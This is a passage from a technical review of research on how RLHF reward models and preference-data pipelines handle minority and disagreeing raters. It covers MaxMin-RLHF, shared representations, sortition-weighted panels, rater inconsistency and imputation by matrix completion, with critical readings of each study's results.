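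The minority's accuracy fell by 22 points when its share dropped from a half to a third, but by only 7 more points when its share dropped to an eleventh. This pattern is expected if pooled scores follow win rates, as the theorem on the Borda count implies. On pairs where two groups firmly disagree, the larger group determines which response scores higher as soon as it supplies more than half of the comparisons. A larger majority widens the gap between the scores but doesn't change their order.

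The same pattern appeared after Chakraborty and colleagues used the reward models to train the language model Tulu2-7B. They repeated the experiment with three pairs of simulated groups and asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. With a 10:1 mix, the trained models won 54–56% of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45–46% by the minority's, so training had apparently made the model slightly worse for the minority. Each test used only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so no single result is convincing, but all three pairs of groups gave similar results.

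### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model for each group. Group membership is usually unknown, so they infer it by expectation-maximization. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that gives that rater's choices, taken together, the highest probability, then refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

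Like other methods that rely on linked judgments, the algorithm needs rater IDs, and it works better with more judgments from each rater. Suppose one reward model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.6, and another gives each 0.4. A single choice favors the first model by 1.5 to 1, but ten choices together favor it by 58 to 1. In the experiment, the algorithm had sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. This was an easy test, because all the raters in a group followed the same prompt and the researchers gave the algorithm the number of groups.

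The next stage trains a single language model, $\pi$, for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big]$$

Here $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

This rule does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of people gain 1 from response $A$ and nothing from $B$, and the other 10% the reverse. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a model trained under this rule gives each response half the time. The minority gets its preferred response 50% of the time instead of never, but the share of all people who get theirs falls from 90% to 50%.

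The rule also compares scores between groups, which Bradley-Terry scores don't support. If 1 were added to every score in the minority's reward model, the model would fit the minority's comparisons equally well. In the example, the majority would then never have the higher score, and the rule would always choose $A$. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

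In the tests with Tulu2-7B, MaxMin won 54.5–60% of comparisons with the original model for every group. But its training data came from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fair comparison is with the single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix. MaxMin beat that model by 1 to 5 points, averaged over the two groups. These tests didn't measure how MaxMin would perform if one group supplied few ratings.

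### When the minority supplies few ratings

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the IMDb experiment with progressively smaller minorities. As the minority's share of the data fell, MaxMin's scores for the minority fell well below those of a model trained with the group's true preferences. MaxMin's results for the minority approached those for the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

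Separate reward models avoid averaging the groups together, but each is trained only on its own group's ratings. In theory, the error in a group's weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies only 100, so the bound on its model's error is ten times what it would be with all 10,000. Because the error depends on the number of comparisons rather than the group's share, the 20% threshold is not a general constant and should be lower in a larger dataset.

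The solution Mukherjee and colleagues propose is to let groups learn from one another where their preferences overlap. They write each group's weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

All groups share the matrix $B$, which turns the encoding of a response (possibly hundreds of numbers) into scores on $K$ traits, such as brevity or correctness. The list $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each trait. Everyone's comparisons help define the traits, so the minority's own comparisons are needed mainly to determine the $K$ numbers in $w_u$. The method assumes that the developer knows who belongs to which group, or has inferred it with an algorithm like the one in MaxMin.

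The experiments are better evidence than the bound Mukherjee and colleagues derive, in which the error for every group shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. The bound is too strong, because it would guarantee the same accuracy for a group that supplied one comparison as for a group that supplied thousands. If the groups had nothing in common, the majority's comparisons would provide no information about the minority's preferences.

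In these training experiments, the majority and minority shared some preferences. In the film-review task, the majority cared only about brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the school mathematics task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed explanations in a question-and-answer style. The table shows the minority's average score after training with each method.

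| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Trained with true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On the reviews, it also raised the majority's score, from 0.445 to 0.693 with a 1% minority. A poor model of the minority's preferences can hurt everyone, because MaxMin may optimize for the wrong goal during much of its training.

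On the mathematics problems, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin's score on these problems fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%. The theory does not explain this drop, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs, and the exact minority share at which separate models start to do better is uncertain.

It is also unclear why the method works. The review experiment used two traits ($K=2$), which is enough to store two unrelated reward models, one in each column of $B$. The shared matrix therefore doesn't require the groups to have anything in common, so the improvement must come from how training reaches its solution.

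Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a case with less room for improvement, using Anthropic's dialogue data. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority cared mostly about harmlessness. The majority had the lower average score, so a rule that favors the worst-off group would tend to favor the majority. On the minority's comparisons, SharedRep raised the win rate against a model trained with the true preferences by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

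### Real groups overlap

Each constructed group in these experiments follows one rule. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that real groups are less uniform. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a language model without safety training, and about three people rated each one.

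Some groups gave different ratings on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of men would agree. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

But people also disagreed a great deal within each group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, considered separately, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. In the constructed IMDb groups, it would be 1. An algorithm that sorts simulated raters perfectly could therefore do much worse with real ones, and a reward model for "women" or "conservatives"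 would still average over many disagreements.

To test how these differences affect training, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models with direct preference optimization on ratings from one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These differences are modest, given that each comparison replaced every rater. If the effect is roughly proportional to a group's share of a pooled dataset, raising that share by ten percentage points would change these scores by less than 0.005.

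A model with a lower score may still have served its raters well. Black participants had given the original responses higher ratings for emotional awareness, so their ratings may have left less for training to correct. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score every model by the same standard, and didn't ask members of each group to judge the model trained on their own group's ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters affects a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model satisfies those raters.

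How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| Approach | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
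| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating per response | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but keeping every rating also provided about three times as many training examples. Using only unanimous ratings did poorly, possibly because only about 15% of responses had them.

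Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both leave one rating per response. Averaging did much better, and nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes the record of who disagreed. Majority voting probably did worse because three raters with five possible answers often all choose differently, which leaves the result to a random draw. This would also explain why it did little better than picking one person's rating.

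The comparison of scales is similarly complicated, because people didn't use the shorter scales. Ali and colleagues converted five-point answers into them and dropped neutral answers from the two-point version. All these results also measure toxicity, not how well the models satisfy people with minority views. They suggest that discarding ratings makes training less effective, but they don't show that keeping them preserves minority preferences.

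### Matching raters to a population

Another approach is to make the raters representative of a population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the kind of lottery that governments use to select citizens' assemblies. Their data came from 1,394 raters in PRISM, whose makeup does not match any country's population. They set quotas so that a panel of 145 would resemble US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Many panels can meet these quotas. The lottery chooses among them so that the rater least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then the second least likely, and so on.

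They tested two ways of using the lottery. The "hard panel" draws 145 raters once and trains only on their comparisons, with equal weight for each person. The "soft panel" keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i L_i$$

Here $q_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i$ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons, and $k$ is the panel size. This loss equals the average loss of hard panels over many draws.

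Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their independent standard was a list of 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 US adults had helped write and vote on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle.

| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Comparisons | Average points per ranking (0–4) |
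|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. In direct comparisons, the hard panel beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time, but the soft panel did so only 52.0% of the time.

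If the hard panel succeeded because its raters were representative, the soft panel should have done about as well, because it has the same demographic target. The two smallest datasets gave the best results, which suggests something else about them mattered. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. When Sana and colleagues shortened training on the small datasets so that the models changed by similar amounts overall, the ranking stayed the same. However, they didn't report results for a panel of 145 raters chosen at random without quotas, which would have separated the effect of representation from that of a small panel. They also trained on only one draw of the hard panel, so its members may have happened to match the principles well.

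The soft panel's 2-point advantage over an even split is therefore the better estimate of what demographic weighting achieves. Even this may be too high, because the soft panel also stopped prolific raters from counting more than others. The match to the US population was also only partial, since just 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

Even if the raters matched the population perfectly, a group that makes up 10% of the population would still lose to the other 90% when ratings are pooled. Weighting helps groups that are underrepresented among the raters but can reduce the influence of overrepresented groups. The evaluation also could not have detected a loss to a minority, because it compared every model with one set of principles for the whole population.

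## Tests on data where several people rated the same item

Most training experiments use artificial groups whose disagreements the researchers designed. Datasets in which several people rated the same item contain real disagreements. Researchers can set some of these items aside, train a model on the rest, and check whether it is less confident about the set-aside items that divided the raters.

### Reward models on divided pairs

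Zhang and colleagues ran this test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in work first posted in 2024. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. HelpSteer2's raters had graded each response separately on a five-point scale, so the researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's two grades as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that Nvidia had left out of the public release.

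By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These include pairs on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, which made up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, and the table shows the main ones.

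| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Most of the minorities in these datasets are people who like shorter answers or fewer headings. In one pair, for example, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word list of things to consider and a 53-word answer. Disputes over refusals are closer to the conflicts of values that worry many researchers, but they were common only in MultiPref.

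Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The next table gives results for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2 grades after the researchers merged the raters' grades for each response.

| Held-out pairs | Average gap between the two scores |
|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
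| Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions | 1.34 |
| All divided pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |

If the model had learned where people disagree, it would have given the two responses in a divided pair similar scores. Instead, the score gap on the most sharply divided pairs was 85% as wide as on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, and wider than the average gap for all divided pairs.

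Training on every individual label made the models less confident in general, although it should in theory let a model match the raters' split. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the predicted chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels. A prediction of 67% would suit a pair that splits raters two to one, not one without opposition. On ties, the predicted chance fell from 66% to 58%. Label smoothing had a similar effect in Kohli's experiment.

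The researchers also tested whether a narrow gap between scores indicates sharp disagreement. The detection score in the table is the chance that a model's gap is narrower on a randomly chosen pair that sharply divided raters than on a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
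|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Grade prediction, merged grades | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Grade prediction, all grades | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |

Every model did slightly worse than guessing, including Skywork and Nemotron, which were among the best reward models of 2024. Ties may explain some of the scores below 0.5, because a model that correctly gives tied responses similar scores appears to mistake the tie for a dispute. Models that give each response a single score can't distinguish an even split among raters from two responses that everyone finds equally good. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response can separate the two cases,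 and they did better on this test.

Developers also evaluate systems by having a language model judge pairs of answers. The judge in this study picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When raters were divided between complying with a harmful-sounding prompt and refusing it, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer trains a system to refuse whenever some people would want it to, the system will score lower on such a test.

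### Several acceptable answers and one target

People who prefer different answers may still find the same answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what developers lose if they keep only the most popular answer to each prompt. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about Malaya and 1963 if it is about the federation that Malaya formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

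The researchers recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and got usable data from 20 people on 107 prompts. The prompts were based on arguments about religion, language, work and government in Malaysian online forums and podcasts. Three language models each wrote a response to every prompt. Three randomly assigned raters said whether each response was acceptable and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the responses, including all or none.

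In 70% of cases, a rater accepted more than one response to a prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, meaning that two or three raters accepted them. A developer who kept one winner per prompt would discard 126 of the 232 responses with majority support. For example, one prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate life, so the developer would keep that answer and discard one about the tension between national identity and business habits, which two of the raters also accepted.

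Picking a winner for each prompt also changed which model's responses looked most popular. The second model's responses had the most approvals in total, 220 compared with 212 for the first model's, but the first model won 57 prompts and the second won 36. The way ties were broken probably explains some of this reversal. Responses tied for first on 44 prompts, and if ties went to whichever response was listed first, the first model would have gained the most.

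The 79% figure doesn't show that different groups of people favored different responses. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if each decision had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in more than one approach. The results also provide little evidence about minorities, because every response that Chua and colleagues counted as lost had majority support.

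They did not train a reward model. A reward model could in principle give two acceptable answers equally high scores, but the usual training data would make this hard to learn. If raters have to choose between two answers they find acceptable, the data record only which one they chose. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so they can't show that both answers were acceptable.

### The line between offensive and hateful

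Raters can also agree that a text is bad but disagree about how bad it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 49% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 51% for "hateful" and 36% for "normal".

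On 405 (43%) of the 950 divided posts in the test set, raters split only between "hateful" and "offensive". The paper concludes that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary. But on the other 57%, at least one rater chose "normal", so raters disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful at all than only about how harmful it was.

The study compared three classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

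| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, divided posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, divided posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong, hateful/offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

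The paper treats the drop in accuracy of 22 to 28 points on divided posts as evidence that majority voting had destroyed information that no training method could recover. But accuracy here means matching the majority label, which on a divided post depends partly on which three people rated it. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hateful. When three random raters split two to one on it, the majority will say "offensive" only 60% of the time. Even a model that predicted the population's views exactly could match the majority label on at most 60% of such posts, which is close to what the classifiers achieved.

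The confidence figures are better evidence of a problem. When the three raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", a wrong prediction is a label that at most one of them chose. The classifier trained on majority labels was 71% confident in such predictions on average. Soft labels reduced this only to 65%, and separate outputs to 50%. But the separate outputs were averaged into one prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model had learned each rater's standard.

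HateXplain also has some evidence on whether the disagreements were mistakes, because raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters gave different labels to a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, the words they highlighted overlapped by 59% on average, about the same as for raters who gave the same label. Some pairs who disagreed highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had evidently read the post, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.

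### Ratings that don't reflect a preference

A rater can read a post carefully and still have no settled view of where offensive speech becomes hateful, so they might choose the other label if asked again a week later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers often mistake such answers for preferences. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart.

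In PRISM, some people rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases (20%), a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved content, such as greetings, on which nobody could have a stable preference, and that in another 14 the response could reasonably be judged in more than one way. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers chose only cases with inconsistent scores, and the classifications are their own interpretations, so the counts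 don't show how common each problem is.

Changes in wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

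Random answers can make a minority look larger than it is. Suppose that 72% of people firmly prefer $A$, 8% firmly prefer $B$, and 20% have no view and pick at random. Then 18% of people will choose $B$, but more than half of them don't prefer it. A model that predicts an 82/18 split matches the ratings perfectly but overstates the true support for $B$ by a factor of more than two. If everyone judged the pair twice, 10% of people would give mixed answers, which would reveal that some were answering at random.

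The same doubt applies to the divided pairs in MultiPref. Four raters with the same preferences would still split on 34% of pairs if each made a mistake on one pair in ten. Requiring at least one rater to have a significant preference excludes some of these accidental splits, and mistakes are less likely to explain cases where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Reading the pairs helps less, because a researcher can usually think of a plausible reason for a split that happened by chance.

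**The inconsistency ratio.** To measure how much unstable ratings matter, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

$$I_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{rater } a\text{'s scores in theme } t)}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

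The ratio is near 0 when a rater scored all the prompts in a theme alike, and near 1 when their scores within a theme varied as much as their scores for prompts picked at random. The researchers interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Dividing by each rater's own variance adjusts for some people using more of the scale than others.

The researchers then simulated majority votes by small groups of raters, with 50 as the threshold for calling a prompt harmful. Leaving out the raters with high ratios changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. If the excluded raters had no real views, noise determined the majority label for nearly a fifth of the prompts, and some apparent minorities or majorities would disappear in cleaner data.

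However, the ratio doesn't compare a rater's repeated answers to the same question, so a rater who follows a firm principle can look inconsistent. A rater who objects only to prompts that ask for practical instructions to cause harm might score those prompts 100 and everything else 0. If there are five themes with five prompts each, and one prompt in each theme asks for such instructions, this rater's ratio is 1.2 in every theme. That is worse than random, even though the rater applies a clear rule and would give exactly the same scores again. A rater who gave every prompt about self-harm 90 without reading past the topic would get a ratio of 0 for that theme.

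By removing people with high ratios, the filter removed many of the more permissive raters. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Guessing could explain part of this, because random scores average about 50, which looks permissive when most scores are higher. But tolerant people who object only to the worst prompts in each theme would produce the same pattern, and the ratio cannot separate them from people who guess. Age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted the ratio, so the main risk is to opinion minorities rather than to any demographic group.

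It is also unclear how many labels changed because the filter removed noise. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also don't report how many labels would change if a random half voted, which would show how much of the effect comes simply from having different voters. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

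Repeating some items would be a fairer test, because it compares each rater only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A rater with unusual but consistent views would pass. Leaving out items with high disagreement, as Nvidia did in HelpSteer2's public release, can discard that rater's judgments.

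Raters who answer consistently may still interpret the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will repeat their own ratings when asked again. If only a few people read the word the second way, they will look like a minority with different values when they have only understood the instructions differently. Detecting this requires interviewing raters or comparing how groups respond to particular items.

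## Experiments that fill in missing ratings

Repeating items shows whether a rater's views are stable, but not what that rater thinks of the thousands of items they never judged. Imputation predicts those missing judgments instead of paying raters for them. If the predictions lean toward the majority, a reward model trained on the completed data will learn from ratings that show less disagreement than exists in the real population.

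### How imputers predict a rating

Ordinary matrix factorization predicts a rating by multiplying a rater's list of numbers by an item's. If one of the numbers tracks crudeness, each rater must like jokes either more or less as they get cruder. Kernel matrix factorization can use the distance between the two lists instead, so a rater can enjoy moderately crude jokes and dislike both milder and cruder ones. Neural collaborative filtering uses a neural network to learn how to combine the lists. None of these methods uses the text, so they have almost no information about an item that nobody has rated.

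A multitask network does take the text as input. In the version that Lowmanstone and colleagues used in 2023, the language model BERT converts a text into numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater converts those numbers into a rating. The training loss skips missing ratings, so each output layer learns only from its own rater's ratings, while BERT learns from everyone's. If a rater gave few ratings, their output layer is poorly trained.

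A model given each rater's identity may still fail to learn the dissenting ratings. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested a model that receives the rater's identity along with the text, and found that it had difficulty predicting minority votes with confidence. Some of those votes may have been mistakes, but the model's design may also have contributed to the problem.

*SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps in one rater's training data with the model's predictions for similar raters. It weights each prediction by how often the two raters agree, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two other raters have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model predicts a 90% chance that the first would label a video "sad" and a 20% chance that the second would. The rater whose label is missing then gets a soft label of 69% "sad".

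If such a prediction is confident enough, SimLabel adds it to the data and recalculates the similarities. This could gradually make a dissenter who has no close match look more like people with other views, because every accepted prediction comes from those people. The study's datasets had at most 13 raters and 70–79% of ratings missing, so raters were much easier to compare than in most preference data.

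### Why a simple completion can erase a minority

Factorization methods assume that a few patterns explain most ratings. Without an assumption like this, a missing rating could have any value. But Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* that this assumption can wipe out a minority's preferences.

They consider a recommender system that looks for the lowest-rank completed matrix that matches the known ratings. A matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. In the following example, each row is a rater, each column is an item, and 0 means no interest. The left matrix holds the true ratings, and the right matrix holds the known ones.

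$$R^*=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{known}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&?&0\\?&1&?\\4&2&?\\0&?&?\end{pmatrix}$$

The first three raters like items 1 and 2, and their rows are all multiples of (2, 1, 0). The fourth rater likes only item 3, so the full matrix has rank 2. Half of the ratings are missing, including the 5.

A matrix of rank 1, in which every row is a multiple of the same pattern, can match the known ratings. The pattern must be (2, 1, 0), because the third row begins with 4 and 2, and the first rater gave item 3 a 0. The fourth rater gave item 1 a 0, so the fourth row must be zero times the pattern, or (0, 0, 0). The completed matrix gets five of the six missing ratings right, but it gives the fourth rater a 0 instead of a 5 for the only item they like.

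Fedorova and colleagues prove the general case. They assume that the majority and the minority like entirely different items, and that the known ratings include none of the minority's positive ratings. Every known rating is then 0, except possibly the majority's ratings of the items it likes. If all ratings other than those are set to 0 in a completion with the lowest possible rank, the result still matches the known ratings, and its rank is no higher. The lowest-rank completion with the most zeros therefore predicts that nobody likes the minority's items.

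Other completions can have the same rank. In the example, if the zeros from the first and fourth raters were also missing, the 5 could take any value without raising the rank. Fedorova and colleagues focus on the completion with the most zeros because it is the easiest to store and compute.

A tiny minority can easily meet the conditions of the proof. In one of the paper's examples, two of ten users each like one item that nobody else likes, and the conditions are met if just those two ratings out of 100 are missing. If each rating had a 1% chance of being known, as in SBIC, both would be missing 98% of the time. A larger group is safer. If 30 raters shared a taste for 100 items, about 30 of their 3,000 ratings would be known, and the chance that none were known would be negligible.

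A minority's preferences can also be lost when no ratings are missing, if the method keeps too few patterns. In the example, the strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 6.7 for the majority and 5 for the fourth rater. A method that keeps only the strongest pattern reproduces the majority's ratings exactly and again replaces the 5 with 0. Fedorova and colleagues prove that when the cutoff falls between the two groups' strengths, majority users get their favorite items and minority users get popular items they don't like. Longer lists of numbers would preserve more patterns, but sparse data often contain too few ratings to estimate them reliably.

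Some systems, such as the factorization behind Community Notes on X, also use an average for each rater and each item. If such a system loses a minority's pattern, its predictions for that minority move toward those averages instead of toward zero.

Even a rater with many known ratings can hold a combination of views that factorization can't represent. Suppose items 1 and 3 have the lists (1, 0) and (−1, 0), because people who like one usually dislike the other, and items 2 and 4 have the lists (0, 1) and (0, −1). Whatever a rater's own list is, the predicted scores for items 1 and 3 are equal and opposite, as are those for items 2 and 4, so the system can never predict that someone likes items 1 and 3 best.

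Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, proved that this can happen even when the system could recommend each item individually. They warn that it may especially affect cultural minorities, who may like both popular items and items from their own culture that most people dislike. They address this by giving each person several lists, so that the system can learn separate interests.

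### What imputation did to six datasets

Lowmanstone and colleagues (2023) filled in the missing ratings in six datasets with kernel factorization, neural collaborative filtering and a multitask network. Neural collaborative filtering predicted held-back ratings more accurately than kernel factorization on all six. It also reduced the average variance of ratings on every dataset, but its effect on the disagreement rate was mixed. The table shows the results for five of the datasets. The variance figures depend on each dataset's rating scale, so their sizes can't be compared across datasets.

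| Dataset | Real ratings per item | Ratings per item after filling in | Change in variance | Change in disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry (sparsely rated part) | 5 | 102 | −0.088 | −6.0 points |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 3–4 | 18 | −0.004 | −0.6 points |
| Sentiment | 4–5 | 1,481 | −0.312 | −10.6 points |
| SBIC | 3 | 304 | −0.044 | +4.4 points |
| Stanford Politeness | 5 | 219 | −6.987 | +18 points |

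These figures compare three to five real ratings per item with as many as 1,481 mostly predicted ones, and the disagreement rate depends on the number of ratings. If people split 70/30 on an item, the expected rate among three random raters is 21%, so a perfect imputer would raise it to 30%. Politeness ratings run from 1 to 25, so the rate can exceed 80% with 219 ratings but not with five, because the most common answer must make up at least a fifth of them. The increases on SBIC and Politeness may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the predictions.

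The drop in variance is better evidence of lost disagreement, because a small sample doesn't make variance look larger on average. But some of the lost variance may have been noise. An imputer that minimizes squared error predicts a rater's average response, which leaves out random variation. If everyone's ratings vary randomly around the same average, the best prediction is the same for all of them, and the filled cells have no variance even though no opinion has been lost.

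The soft labels are similarly hard to interpret. On SBIC, the average KL divergence between the original and completed labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.47, depending on the method. A label from three random raters diverges from a true 70/30 split by 0.21 on average, so sampling noise could account for much of the change.

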